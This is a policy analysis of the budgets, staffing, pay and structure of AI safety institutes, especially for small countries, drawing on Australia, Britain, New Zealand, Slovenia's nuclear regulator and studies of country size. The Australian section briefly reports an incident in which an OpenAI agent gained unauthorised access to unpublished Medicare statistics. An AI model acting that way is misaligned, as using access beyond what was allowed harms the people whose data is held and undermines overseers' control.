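The Australian government gave its institute A$29.9 million over four years, with A$3.5 million in the first financial year and an average of A$8.8 million a year for the remaining three. At the $200,000 per person assumed for the hypothetical institute, the first year's funding would pay fewer than a dozen people and leave nothing for computing. The average annual funding over all four years would barely cover the wages of 25 people.

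Dudley-Nicholson reported that Pocock asked at a Senate hearing why the institute would get so little compared with its British and Canadian counterparts. Pocock also asked why the government had not publicly announced appointing Kate Conroy, who had led AI work at the Royal Australian Air Force, as the institute's general manager for AI governance. Ayres replied that the institute had received "substantial investment", was still recruiting and would "get stronger and better over time". He added that Britain and Canada had also placed their institutes inside government departments.

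Ayres was right about the legal form but did not answer the question about money. Pocock's comparison with Britain is sound, since the British institute had about 16 times as much money per year as the Australian one. The comparison with Canada is weaker, because Canada's C$50 million covers five years and the two countries spend nearly the same per head. But equal spending per head helps little when most of the costs are fixed. The Australian institute has about 70% as much money as the Canadian one, and testing a model takes just as long in either country.

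The opinion article *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, published in Pearls and Irritations, calls for up to A$100 million a year, about 0.014% of a federal budget of A$735 billion. The institute's funding now averages 0.001%. The article argues that a strong institute would attract a testing and compliance industry to Australia and keep regulators from being too cautious out of ignorance, but it doesn't estimate how large that industry might be. Its figures show that Australia could afford to spend far more, so the institute's size reflects priorities.

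In July 2026 the government added an Office of AI to oversee the design of national AI standards. The institute's position later changed because of an incident on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to unpublished statistics held by Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the breach in August and told the government on 10 September. The government said no medical or bank records had been exposed.

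The breach led to calls for more money and staff for both AI bodies. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Pearlman that Australia had no federal oversight of AI models. She wanted the Office of AI to help oversee their testing, although the government had set up the institute to test models. Because both bodies were new and worked in the same field, specialists could reasonably disagree about how to divide the work.

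On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a third body, a regulator with the power to impose penalties. The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026) reports that he accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare breach, including one that would require AI companies to report cyber incidents. The National AI Plan had ruled out new AI-specific laws less than a year earlier.

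According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator would be able to penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The institute would stay in the industry department and carry out these checks. It would still have no power to give orders, but the regulator could fine companies that refused to be tested.

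This arrangement gives the institute a more secure purpose, because a later government that closed it would deprive a regulator of assessments it depends on. The work also becomes more demanding, because a government can use a rough test result as advice, but a company facing a large penalty will challenge the method, and the institute will need staff who can defend it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for these staff.

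A smaller country should be careful about copying Australia's whole structure. Australia will have three separate bodies to do testing, write standards and enforce them, and each will need its own management and people who understand AI. New Zealand has a fifth of Australia's population but would face similar fixed costs for each body if it copied this structure.

### Institutes inside existing bodies

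Each of the four institutes with known budgets sits inside a larger body that can handle its payroll, premises and procurement. In *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), Osborne Clarke expected the British institute to leave the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and become an arm's-length body, but it was still part of DSIT a year later.

Then the new government of Andy Burnham abolished DSIT. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* reports that the institute will move to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganisations take twelve months, during which developers produce about three generations of advanced models. The institute has so far outlasted two prime ministers and its host department. This is the best evidence of durability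 from any of the existing institutes, but it comes from the one with the most money.

The American centre also depends on its host. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a discussion draft of a bill, gives the centre its own section. If enacted, that section would make it harder for a later administration to close the centre or change its purpose.

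Singapore, France and India built their institutes largely out of organisations they already had. Whether these count as dedicated institutes depends on the definition. A reasonable one requires an institute to have its own mandate, budget line and staff for AI safety, which excludes agencies that only take on extra duties.

In May 2024 Singapore's government designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the country's AI safety institute. The centre already had researchers, premises and funding. It was set up to study trust in digital technology generally, so some of its staff and budget may go to work other than AI safety.

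In early 2025, France created a national institute for AI evaluation and security as a federation of existing bodies, without setting up a new legal entity. Its members are the state cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national testing laboratory and a government unit of digital specialists. The federation has a name and a mandate, but its members employ the experts, so it meets only part of the test. An agency head who needs those experts for other work can take them back, which is less likely to happen at an institute with its own staff.

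India announced its institute in January 2025 on what it calls a hub-and-spoke model, in which a government hub sets the direction and universities and research institutes do the work. This is the loosest of the three arrangements. The hub can start or stop a project without hiring or dismissing anyone, but the expertise remains in the universities, and a professor working on a two-year grant cannot easily interrupt that work to test a model that arrives a week before its release.

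India's choice may also reflect different aims. Araujo and colleagues suggested that a second wave of institutes might give more weight to innovation or the benefits of AI alongside safety, and that these might appeal to developing countries. They noted that people in the field in India were most concerned with what AI would do for health, education and agriculture. An institute with those aims needs doctors and teachers as much as specialists in cyberattacks, and universities can supply both.

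South Korea's solution resembles Singapore's, since it placed its institute inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large public laboratory.

The Singaporean form looks the most practical for a small country because it requires just one good research centre, which Estonia or New Zealand could plausibly provide. The French form needs several strong agencies, and the Indian form needs a broad range of universities. If a country has a dozen qualified people, splitting them among four organisations would make it harder for any group to carry out a full test. Using an existing centre saves on premises, management and recruitment, but a university laboratory may not have the security that an unreleased model requires.

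### Countries without an institute

New Zealand is a useful comparison because it is rich, small and close to Australia, but has no institute. In *Going for Growth* (2025), a Cabinet paper from the business and innovation ministry (MBIE), the science minister proposed the country's first AI strategy. He wanted the government to take a "light touch" and help businesses adopt AI. It would use existing privacy, consumer protection and human rights laws, and its rules would be no more restrictive than those of comparable OECD countries.

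The paper never mentions an AI safety institute, so it gives no reason for declining one, but its reasoning suggests why the idea did not come up. The minister worried mainly that New Zealand was falling behind. It was the only OECD country without an AI strategy, and 68% of its small and medium businesses had no plans to evaluate or invest in AI. He saw the strategy partly as a signal to foreign investors, and a body that looks for dangers in AI systems would have done little to send that signal.

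Cost does not appear to have been decisive. According to the paper, the government would pay for the strategy's activities from existing budgets or separate appropriations, which leaves room for new spending. New Zealand was also about to set up an Institute for Advanced Technology, so it was willing to create a new public technology body when it saw an economic return. The hypothetical $9 million institute would have cost each New Zealander $1.70 a year.

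A shortage of people may have been a bigger obstacle. The minister acknowledged that New Zealand had done little to train AI specialists and struggled to keep skilled technical staff. He raised this as a problem for businesses, but an institute would have had to hire from the same small group.

Many of the universities, research institutes and companies that saw a draft disagreed with the minister's approach and wanted more direct government action, including investment in national capabilities. The Privacy Commissioner wrote that the strategy covered the benefits of AI well but missed the chance to fully consider its risks. He cited a survey of 47 countries in which four out of five New Zealanders thought AI regulation was inadequate. He did not ask for an institute either, and thought updating the Privacy Act was more achievable.

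Small members of the European Union, such as Ireland, Luxembourg, Denmark and the Baltic states, can leave general-purpose models to the Commission's AI Office. That gives each of them a good argument against paying for a national institute as well. Germany decided to have one anyway, but it can spread the cost over some 84 million people. Switzerland is outside the Union and cannot count on the AI Office in the same way.

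In September 2026 the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a call for control of the most advanced AI models. Pearlman reports that Australia and more than 20 other countries, including Singapore, backed it at the United Nations. Diplomacy like this costs very little and can be influential if enough countries join. But the governments that signed the call will still need someone to tell them whether a given model is dangerous, and most will have to get that information from abroad.

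## Recruiting and keeping specialists in a small country

A government that can afford an institute still has to find people to work in it. An institute can buy half as much computing, but it can hire a biologist half-time only if another employer fills the rest of that person's week.

### The smallest workable team

Suppose an institute covers cyberattacks, biology, model behaviour (for example, whether a model acts differently when it recognises a test) and statistics, which it needs to separate real results from chance. It needs at least four experts, one in each field, or eight if work in every field is to continue when an expert leaves. It also needs a director, engineers to run the computers, and staff to handle security and contracts.

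Britain's AI Security Institute recruits for these fields separately. Its 2026 job adverts include *Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, for a biology post, and *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*, for a post in model transparency. A single field may also need two kinds of people. *Misuse Red Team*, the institute's advert for the group that attacks models' safeguards, distinguishes research scientists, who choose the questions and design the experiments, from research engineers, who build the systems that run them. Staff can combine the two roles.

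How often a field has nobody in it depends on how long experts stay and how long it takes to replace them. Another of the institute's adverts, *Cyber Security researcher*, is for people who can stay at least 24 months. If everyone left after exactly two years and each replacement took six months to arrive, every post would be empty for six months in every 30, or 20% of the time. With *n* experts per field, the share of time in which all four fields had somebody would be

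*(1 − 0.2ⁿ)⁴*

This comes to 41% with one expert per field and 85% with two. The table also gives results for experts who stay four years.

| Team | All fields covered if experts stay two years | All fields covered if experts stay four years |
|---|---|---|
| Four people, one per field | 41% | 62% |
| Eight people, two per field | 85% | 95% |
| Four people who each stand in for one colleague | 87% | 96% |

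Four specialists who can stand in for each other do as well on this measure as eight who can't. Each would cover one other field, with the cyber expert standing in for the biologist, the biologist for the behaviour specialist, and so on. But the calculation counts a field as covered even when the stand-in is doing two jobs at once and knows the second one less well. It also assumes that departures are unrelated, when a company could hire both cyber experts in the same month and leave their field uncovered.

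The four-person national team, estimated earlier to cost $1 million a year, therefore has no cover unless its members can do each other's work. A team of eight with the same computing budget would cost $1.8 million. Iceland's total cost as a member of the eight-country pool would then rise from $1.75 million to $2.55 million a year, or about $6.50 per resident.

### Pay

The AI Security Institute offers its technical staff an ordinary civil service salary plus a "technical allowance", which makes up almost half of total pay at the top level.

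| Level | Total pay | Base salary | Technical allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

The institute also pays 28.97% of the base salary into a pension. A Level 6 specialist therefore costs about £152,000 a year before payroll taxes, which is close to the $200,000 per person assumed for the hypothetical institute. The EU's AI Office pays much less, starting at $52,000 for senior technical posts.

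A small country's usual pay for technical officials may be even lower. Slovenia's nuclear regulator spent €1.93 million on salaries in 2024, according to the *Slovenian Report for 10th Review Meeting*, prepared under the Convention on Nuclear Safety. It had about 45 staff, including administrators, so the average salary was around €43,000 ($47,000). The lowest salary in the British table is nearly twice that. Living costs are lower in Slovenia, but an AI specialist who can work in London will still notice the difference.

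The British institute cannot match what AI developers pay. The Indian Express reports that many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies, and that it pays at most about $195,000 a year to anyone below its senior leaders. A $2 million package spread over four years would still pay more than two and a half times that maximum each year. Joining can also mean giving up shares. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair and an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest and called the choice "expensive".

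People still join Britain's AI Security Institute, some for what they describe as a government "tour of duty". Its recruitment page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, offers them unreleased models to work on, plenty of computing and contact with the prime minister's AI adviser. A small institute would struggle to offer the first two, so it would probably have to pay more than Britain for the same person or look for people with a reason to live in the country, such as citizens who have worked abroad and want to come home.

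The British institute's leadership has also changed. Its recruitment page identifies Geoffrey Irving as former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as former research director, and in 2026 Adam Beaumont was its interim director. Leaders may move for many reasons, so these changes don't establish a turnover rate, but they suggest that money and prestige cannot keep every senior scientist in post. An institute with eight experts would lose an eighth of its expertise if one left.

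### What happens to specialists in small administrations

*Small States and Bureaucracy* (Randma-Liiv, 2002) reviews research on civil services in countries with fewer than two million people, which would include Iceland and Estonia but not New Zealand or Singapore. It concludes that a small administration works differently from a large one because individuals and their relationships matter more than formal posts.

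Officials in small countries have several roles because the state does nearly as many kinds of work as a large one with far fewer people. Forum.lu's *How size matters* points out that Luxembourg has 28,875 civil servants, not many more than the German state of Saarland, but must carry out the same EU law as Germany. A specialist in a small country has to cover many subjects and may not master any of them. Randma-Liiv adds that officials with one speciality tend to favour it over their other duties. If an institute asked its cyber expert to cover biology too, the expert might therefore do the cyber tests well but neglect the biology tests.

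Some jobs also involve too little specialist work to fill a week. The state must then pay a full salary for an expert it needs only part-time, or add unrelated duties to the job. A biologist at an institute that tested two models a year could easily be in this position.

Managers in a small administration often shape a job around the person available, whereas those in a large one define the job first and then look for someone to fill it. A whole unit can flourish or collapse when one person moves. If nobody else knows a rare specialist's field well enough to write the job description, the specialist decides what the job is. There may also be nobody in the country who can tell whether the specialist is any good, and several writers Randma-Liiv cites argue that this has let people get away with poor work. An AI institute could reduce this danger by having a foreign institute review its tests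 once a year.

Personal ties make criticism harder. People in a small society expect to meet each other again as colleagues, neighbours or relatives, so they learn to avoid open disputes. The historian and geographer David Lowenthal called this "managed intimacy". Managers in small states also tend to review weak staff too kindly.

These ties would be a bigger problem for an AI institute when it tests local systems than when it tests the most advanced models. Foreign companies build those models, and an Icelandic tester is less likely to know their staff than a British one is. The UK's AI Security Institute employs former staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Icelander is much more likely to know the people at the bank, hospital or ministry that has put a model to use. Local systems are also the ones a small country has most reason to test itself.

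A small organisation has few levels and few senior posts, so an able specialist may run out of promotions within a few years and leave for a larger organisation or country. Some governments respond by creating senior posts that the work does not justify, occasionally for officials with no subordinates. Specialists in small countries may also lack the conferences, associations and colleagues that keep them up to date, a condition one author in the review calls "professional loneliness". AI specialists can talk to colleagues abroad online, but not about confidential tests.

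#### The claimed advantages

Being small is also supposed to help, because when officials know each other, information travels quickly and departments can coordinate without committees. A tester who found that a model leaked personal data might be able to phone the right person in every affected ministry that same afternoon. Small administrations are also used to changing their structures as problems change, which would suit a field where tests stop being useful within a year. Randma-Liiv and Sarapuu argue in *Small states as poster children of robust governance?* (2025) that small states cope well with turbulence because their officials can do several jobs, set priorities pragmatically and trust each other.

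People describe these advantages more confidently than the evidence supports. Randma-Liiv and Sarapuu draw their conclusion from a combination of two existing bodies of research, without new measurements. The 2002 review relies heavily on studies of small Commonwealth and island states, and Randma-Liiv notes that nobody had tested the claim that ministers and senior officials in small states are easier to reach. *Guest editorial*, an article on how small states govern in a crisis, also says that researchers know little about how these traits work under pressure.

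The evidence for the drawbacks comes from much the same literature, so it deserves similar caution. But some drawbacks follow from small numbers. An organisation with eight experts has few senior posts, whatever the national culture. Quick coordination depends on people choosing to cooperate, and personal relationships in a small society can be hostile as well as friendly. Informal decisions also leave fewer records, which is a serious problem for a body that must defend its test results.

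### Nuclear safety in Slovenia

Nuclear safety is an older field in which small countries have had to maintain rare expertise. Slovenia has about 2.1 million people and one nuclear power plant, at Krško, which it owns jointly with Croatia. The Slovenian Nuclear Safety Administration oversees the plant and industrial uses of radiation, and a second body oversees medical and veterinary uses. In April 2022 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sent a team of foreign regulators to review both bodies. *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to Slovenia* (2022) records that the Nuclear Safety Administration had 41 employees and the second body had six.

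The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission had roughly 2,800 staff in 2024 and oversaw 94 power reactors, or about 30 people per reactor. At the end of that year, Slovenia's main regulator had 46 people for one power reactor, at the Krško plant, which itself employs 656 people. Both regulators have other duties, so the ratios are rough, but they show that a regulator needs a minimum staff however few reactors it oversees. Slovenia's regulator has more people per reactor, but only a sixtieth of the American total to cover all the specialities that nuclear safety requires.

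The IAEA team found that neither Slovenian regulator had enough competent staff. The main regulator had limited expertise in estimating how accidents could develop and how likely they are, and some areas of nuclear safety lacked adequate expertise. Both regulators had inspected lower-risk sites less often and postponed work on support functions. Earlier IAEA missions had told the government that the regulators were short of resources.

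Resignations do not seem to have caused the shortage, since three people joined the main regulator in 2024 and nobody left. The government limits how many people its agencies may employ, and it plans staffing each year by headcount, without considering skills. Its quota for the regulator in 2024 and 2025 was 44 full-time staff, three more than the regulator had at the end of 2021. The regulator has used short-term project contracts to get round the limit. An AI institute under the same rules could be unable to hire willing candidates even if it had the money.

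Slovenia's nuclear regulator usually recruits people with no background in nuclear safety and trains them. Recruits take courses in Ljubljana and at IAEA workshops, and many have studied the plant's American reactor technology at the US regulator's training centre in Tennessee. This works because the plant has been running since the early 1980s, so what a recruit learns in two years will be useful for decades. If an AI institute trained beginners for two years, the models and most of the tests would change in the meantime, and the newly trained staff could choose among employers around the world.

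International work also takes up a good deal of the regulator's small budget. In 2024 it spent €432,000 of its €3.13 million on membership fees for international bodies and American research programmes, more than three times what it spent on outside work in nuclear safety. In 2022 international activities took up the equivalent of three full-time staff. AI institutes face the same demand. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) warns that cooperation takes staff time, and that the many international bodies dealing with AI draw on the same small group of knowledgeable officials. An institute with eight staff would struggle to do any testing if three of them were occupied with meetings.

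#### Outside experts

Slovenia fills the gaps in its expertise with technical support organisations, which are research institutes, laboratories and firms that the regulators authorise to assess safety. For certain applications, the law requires the plant to obtain an independent assessment from one of them, which the plant pays for. The regulator reads the assessment, orders another if necessary and makes the decision itself. It may not rely on the assessment alone and must explain how it took the conclusions into account.

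This brings in expertise that the regulator couldn't afford to employ. It also creates a conflict of interest, because the same organisations sell services to the plant whose safety they assess. A small country has few alternatives. Two laboratories, one of them at the Jožef Stefan Institute, do most of the monitoring of workers' radiation doses and the environment. Authorisations last up to five years, and the regulators typically audit an organisation no more than once in that time.

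### Ways to fill the gaps

#### Exemptions from pay scales

Paying a few specialists much more would add little to a small country's spending. Raising the pay of eight experts from $47,000, the average at Slovenia's nuclear regulator, to $170,000, which is in the upper half of the British range, would cost about $1 million a year, or less than 50 cents per Slovenian. But others will ask for the same increase. Giving it to all 46 of the regulator's staff would cost $5.7 million a year, more than the regulator's whole budget.

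A separate allowance like the British one makes the exemption easier to limit, because the government can tie it to a skill and leave the ordinary pay scale unchanged. The allowance won't bring pay close to what AI developers offer. A more realistic aim is to match pay at local banks and software companies, which compete for many of the same people.

#### Hiring from abroad

Several authors in Randma-Liiv's review think small states should recruit at least some specialists abroad, although civil service laws often restrict hiring to citizens. Britain has relaxed this restriction for its institute, which can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff must still meet the civil service's nationality rules.

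Security clearance is a harder limit on hiring foreign experts. According to the AI Security Institute, the two lower levels of national security vetting usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level usually requires ten. Not every post needs vetting, but if a small country copied these rules, foreign experts who came for two years would usually be unable to do secret work until the end of their stay.

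CSIS reports that some institutes have opened offices in cities such as San Francisco, where the specialists are. A small country could place two people in London or San Francisco for little more than their salaries and rent. They would be close to developers and other testers but far from the ministries they advise.

#### Secondments and shared training

A secondment lets an official work at a larger institute and bring the experience home. A team of eight loses an eighth of its experts during the secondment, and the larger institute may offer the official a permanent job at twice the salary. Under the residence rules, an Estonian who had spent only one year in London would usually not qualify for vetting and might never see the most sensitive tests. Secondments therefore seem better for learning general methods than for gaining access to secrets.

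Small countries can also train people together. Bocconi University's *small states smart solutions* describes specialised courses for civil servants run by the Organisation of Eastern Caribbean States, whose members could not afford them separately. A shared course in AI evaluation would need only a few teachers and would give isolated specialists colleagues to consult afterwards. European medicines regulators share specialist staff across borders.

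#### University posts

An institute that cannot keep a specialist such as a biologist busy all week can create a joint post with a university. The university pays half the salary and provides colleagues, students and a career ladder, so the specialist can become a professor even when the institute has no senior vacancy.

The institute has to agree in advance with the university whose work takes priority when a model arrives during the exam period. It also needs to know who funds the expert's research, because a professor whose laboratory depends on free computing from a developer has a reason to judge that developer's models leniently. Joint posts look like the best of these remedies for biology and statistics, where the skill exists outside AI and changes more slowly. They suit cyber testing less well because it often requires secure premises and quick work.

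#### Contracts with private evaluators

An institute can also pay a company to run the tests. Large institutes do some of their work with outsiders too. The British red team, for example, may collaborate with Gray Swan, a private AI security company. A contract gives a small country a full team for the few weeks it needs one, and the contractor pays to replace staff who leave.

Slovenia's way of paying for assessments would be difficult to copy. Slovenia can make the plant pay because the plant needs the state's permission to operate. An AI institute without legal powers would have to pay for tests itself or rely on a developer to pay voluntarily, and an evaluator that hoped for more work from the developer might hesitate to report bad results.

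The institute also needs enough expertise of its own to judge outside assessments. In some technical areas, Slovenia's main nuclear regulator would struggle to carry out a full review itself and depends largely on such assessments. It must still justify its decisions, even though it cannot check everything they are based on. An IAEA team warned that a lack of competent staff could compromise the independence of the country's regulators.

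Some of a contractor's work is easy to check. If a contractor marks 1,000 answers about pathogens and gets 10% of the marks wrong, an expert who re-marks 30 answers chosen at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one error. If only 2% are wrong, the chance falls to 45%, so a clean sample of 30 is good evidence against careless marking but doesn't rule out occasional mistakes.

It is harder to notice what the contractor failed to find. A model may look harmless because the testers gave it too few attempts, too little computing power or poor instructions, and re-marking its answers will not reveal this. The government can check for this by giving the contractor a public model that another institute has tested thoroughly. If the contractor finds much less than that institute did, its methods are probably too weak for a new model as well. Someone in the government has to choose the comparison,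 understand why the results differ and decide whether the difference matters.

Questioning a contractor's test report takes at least one person per field who has run such tests and still runs some. In the example with four fields, contracting could cut the experts from eight to four, plus someone to manage the contracts. The four would still need to be able to cover for each other, so that someone can question the contractor's report if a field loses its expert.

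The Slovenian expert organisations did not have to tell the regulators in advance when they subcontracted work or changed their staff, and the IAEA team suggested that they should. If an AI institute chooses a company because of its two best testers, the contract should require the company to give notice before anyone else does the work.

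## Statistical studies of size and administrative cost

Slovenia's nuclear regulator is a single case. Economists and political scientists have looked for a cost of smallness in data on many countries, and their results depend on how they set up the comparison.

### Spending in large and small countries

Alesina and Wacziarg found a link between small country size and high public consumption. Ram tested it with 41 years of data from more than 150 countries. When he pooled all countries and years, as they had, he got the same result. The link largely disappeared when he gave each country its own fixed baseline, so that the estimate came only from changes within countries over time.

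The pooled calculation mostly shows whether Malta spends a larger share of its income than Germany, while the one with fixed starting levels shows whether Malta's share fell as its population grew. A government deciding whether to set up an institute cares more about the difference between countries, since Estonia will not grow to Germany's size. But Malta and Germany also differ in history, trade and politics, and any of these could explain why one spends a larger share.

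Krieger and Meierrieks (2020), in *Population size and the size of government*, reached the opposite conclusion to Alesina and Wacziarg. Using data from 130 countries for 1970 to 2014, they found that government consumption takes a larger share of national income in the long run as population grows. Their main criticism of earlier work is that population and government spending both tend to rise over time, so they can look related even when neither affects the other. World population doubled during those years, and governments often expand in a crisis and fail to shrink afterwards. Countries also share booms and recessions, so their figures are not independent. Krieger and Meierrieks used a model that allows for both problems.

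The method needs long, unbroken data series, so the study excludes most countries that became independent after 1990. These include Estonia and Slovenia, which had to build a whole state for one or two million people. The study also had to show that population and government size really move together in the long run. Its test assumes they do unless the data contradict it, so passing it is fairly weak evidence.

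Krieger and Meierrieks suggest that large populations need bigger governments because they have more crime, more conflict, more crowded services and more interest groups to satisfy. Even if this is right, the fixed-cost theory still applies to an AI safety institute, because none of these things makes it more expensive to test an AI model.

Government spending as a share of income is also too coarse a measure to detect the cost of one technical body. The hypothetical $9 million institute would cost 0.06% of Icelandic public spending, so Iceland would need about 17 of them to raise that spending by 1%. A country could pay far too much per head for a dozen specialist agencies without visibly changing the totals these economists studied.

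### National outcomes

Rose (2006), in *Size Really Doesn't Matter*, compared 200 countries over forty years and found that small countries trade more with the rest of the world but are not systematically different from large ones in other ways. This is evidence against the possibility that a small country gets worse government than a large one when both spend the same share of their income.

His companion paper, *Well-Being in the Small and in the Large* (Rose, 2006), relates population to 19 measures, from life expectancy to the rule of law, in three ways. It covers up to 208 countries and territories at ten-year intervals from 1960 to 2000. The first method used population alone. The second added 29 controls, such as region, language, climate and whether a territory is a dependency. The third used land area to predict population, because good or bad conditions might themselves have affected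 how many people lived in a country.

Six of the 57 resulting estimates were statistically significant at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. Three of the six showed that larger countries are more diverse in language or religion, which does not measure how well their governments work. The other three suggested that larger countries are slightly poorer, have fewer civil rights or are more democratic, but none of these results was significant in all three calculations.

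One of the 19 measures, an index of government effectiveness, comes close to testing whether small states can run expert bodies. It covers public services, the competence of civil servants and their independence from political pressure, and most countries score between −2 and 2. With the controls, Rose estimates that a country's score is 0.01 points lower for each additional unit of the natural logarithm of population, with a standard error of 0.04. Britain has about 50 times as many people as Estonia, a difference of 3.9 units, so the estimate puts Britain 0.04 points below Estonia, with a 95% range from 0.35 below to 0.27 above. That range is consistent with a moderate advantage for big states, but not a huge one.

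An average over the whole civil service can also hide a weakness in one part of it. Slovenia could score well for its schools, courts and tax offices even if its nuclear regulator had too few accident specialists.

Damijan, Damijan and Parcero (2024), in *Is there a size premium for nations?*, argue that Rose missed real differences because he treated population as a continuous variable, whereas some public goods come only in whole units. They give the example of independent monitoring of national airspace, which a very small state cannot afford but a somewhat larger one can. They therefore sorted some 200 countries into population classes, with limits at 1, 5, 15 and 40 million, and used data at five-year intervals from 1960 to 2015.

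This is closer to the problem of an AI institute, which also has a minimum workable size. Countries with under 15 million people differed significantly from all others on 12 of 17 economic indicators. The small countries had incomes 58% higher on average, larger governments relative to their economies, and growth that varied more from year to year. They also seemed to pay more per person for essential public goods and to get less for their money in health and education.

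The 58% does not establish a benefit of being small. Damijan and colleagues themselves suggest that running a small state is expensive, so the regions that become and stay independent tend to be those that can afford it. Wealth would then explain why these countries are small. Some of the smallest countries are also tax havens, whose incomes owe more to their tax laws than to their size. The paper controls for many lasting features of countries, including geography, language and natural resources. It cannot give each country its own fixed starting level, as Ram did, because a country's size class never changes and the fixed level would absorb the effect of size.

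### The middle-size hypothesis

Medium-sized countries may have the best administrations. In *Finding the Golden Mean*, Jugl (2019) proposed that public services improve with population at first, as the state spreads its fixed costs and hires specialists, and then get worse as the bureaucracy becomes too large to manage. She tested this by comparing countries at one point in time and by using a model that separates lasting differences between countries from changes within them. Both tests supported this inverted-U pattern, worldwide and among democracies alone.

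The theory of fixed costs predicts the rising half of this curve. Jugl's later book, *Country Size and Public Administration* (2022), combines worldwide indicators with a comparison of Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Germany. In her account, large administrations gain from specialisation but struggle to coordinate, and her description of small ones is close to Randma-Liiv's.

Rose's data give Jugl less support. He added a squared term, which lets the fitted line bend, and it made almost no difference to his results. His failure to find a relationship is therefore probably not due to fitting a straight line, which can come out nearly flat when the data form an upside-down U. He and Jugl used different data and models, so this doesn't refute her, but it does suggest that the curve is not strong enough to appear regardless of the data and model used.

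For a small country, how far it scores below the peak of the curve matters more than the curve's shape. If the best-sized state scored only a tenth of a point more than Estonia, Estonia could ignore the difference. The curve falls for larger states because hundreds of thousands of officials are difficult to manage, which has little to do with an institute of 25 people.

### What the Danish mergers changed

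All these studies compare places that differ in more than size. The ideal experiment would take identical countries, merge some of them at random and compare their costs years later. Denmark did something roughly similar with its municipalities.

On 1 January 2007 the number of Danish municipalities fell from 271 to 98, and their average population rose from about 20,000 to 55,000. The national government drove the reform and told municipalities with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants to merge or to enter a binding partnership with a larger neighbour. The reform merged 239 municipalities into 66 new ones and left 32 unchanged.

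Blom-Hansen, Houlberg and Serritzlew (2014), in *Size, Democracy, and the Economic Costs of Running the Political System*, used this reform to see whether larger units spend less on administration. Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the merged municipalities with the change in the others:

*effect = (merged after − merged before) − (unmerged after − unmerged before)*

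Suppose administration cost 5,000 kroner per inhabitant in the merging municipalities before the reform and 4,700 after it, while in the others it fell from 4,500 to 4,400. The merged municipalities saved 300 kroner per inhabitant, but they would probably have saved 100 anyway, so the merger accounts for 200. The subtraction removes the effect of anything that always made a municipality cheap or expensive to run, such as its geography, and of anything that affected all municipalities in the same year, such as a national pay rise.

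The result is much more credible because the national government imposed the reform. When municipalities choose whether to merge, those that do may be in financial trouble or have unusually good managers. Their costs might then have changed even without a merger, and a researcher could wrongly attribute the change to size. A national requirement based on population removes most of this problem.

Comparing merged Danish municipalities with those that stayed out doesn't remove all bias. Municipalities still had a say in whom they merged with. The 32 that stayed out were mostly large enough already, and costs in larger municipalities might have changed differently even without the mergers. Those about to merge also had a reason to spend freely in 2005 and 2006, because their future partners would share the bill. That would raise pre-merger spending and make the later saving look bigger than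 it was.

Blom-Hansen and colleagues found that the mergers reduced administrative costs per inhabitant. But administration is only a small part of a Danish municipality's spending. Two years later the same three researchers and Daniel Treisman published *Jurisdiction Size and Local Government Policy Expenditure* (2016), which applied the same method to spending on municipal services. Most services cost about the same after a merger as before. Higher spending in some areas offset savings in others, leaving no clear overall saving even before counting the cost of the mergers.

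Both results fit the simple cost formula *F/N + v*. Two municipalities that merge need one mayor, one chief executive and one finance department instead of two of each, but they still need the same number of teachers and care workers.

An AI safety institute is nearly all fixed cost, so the finding on administration applies to it better than the one on services. But the Danish savings came from closing existing offices, whereas Iceland and Estonia have no institutes to merge, so a joint institute would only save them money they might never have chosen to spend. A municipality of 55,000 people can also find the accountants and caseworkers it needs locally, so the mergers don't show whether a larger unit can more easily hire someone who can test a model for dangerous knowledge of biology.

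### Why shared services often fail to save money

Countries that pool an institute share one function but stay separate, so the arrangement is more like several public bodies sharing a payroll office than like a merger. Britain has tried such sharing among public bodies on a large scale.

From 2004 the British government encouraged departments to move their payroll, finance, personnel and purchasing work into shared service centres. The National Audit Office (2012), Britain's public spending watchdog, examined five of them in *Efficiency and reform in government corporate functions through shared service centres*. The centres were expected to cost £0.9 billion to build and run by the end of 2010-11 but cost £1.4 billion. The government had expected savings of £159 million by then, but the departments that tracked the benefits reported a net cost of £255 million.

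The auditors found that departments had asked for services tailored to their own ways of working, so the centres had to run many versions of the same process. That made the systems complicated and expensive. Departments could also choose whether to join, and some centres never got the volume of work they needed. An overrun of half a billion pounds is hard to dismiss, but the audit had no comparison group, so it cannot show what the departments would have spent without the centres.

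English councils provide a better test because there are hundreds of them and only some chose to share services. *The Effect of Shared Service Centers on Administrative Intensity in English Local Government* (Elston and Dixon, 2020) followed councils over several years and measured the proportion of their resources spent on administration. If sharing produced economies of scale, that proportion should have fallen in the councils that joined, but the study found no such fall.

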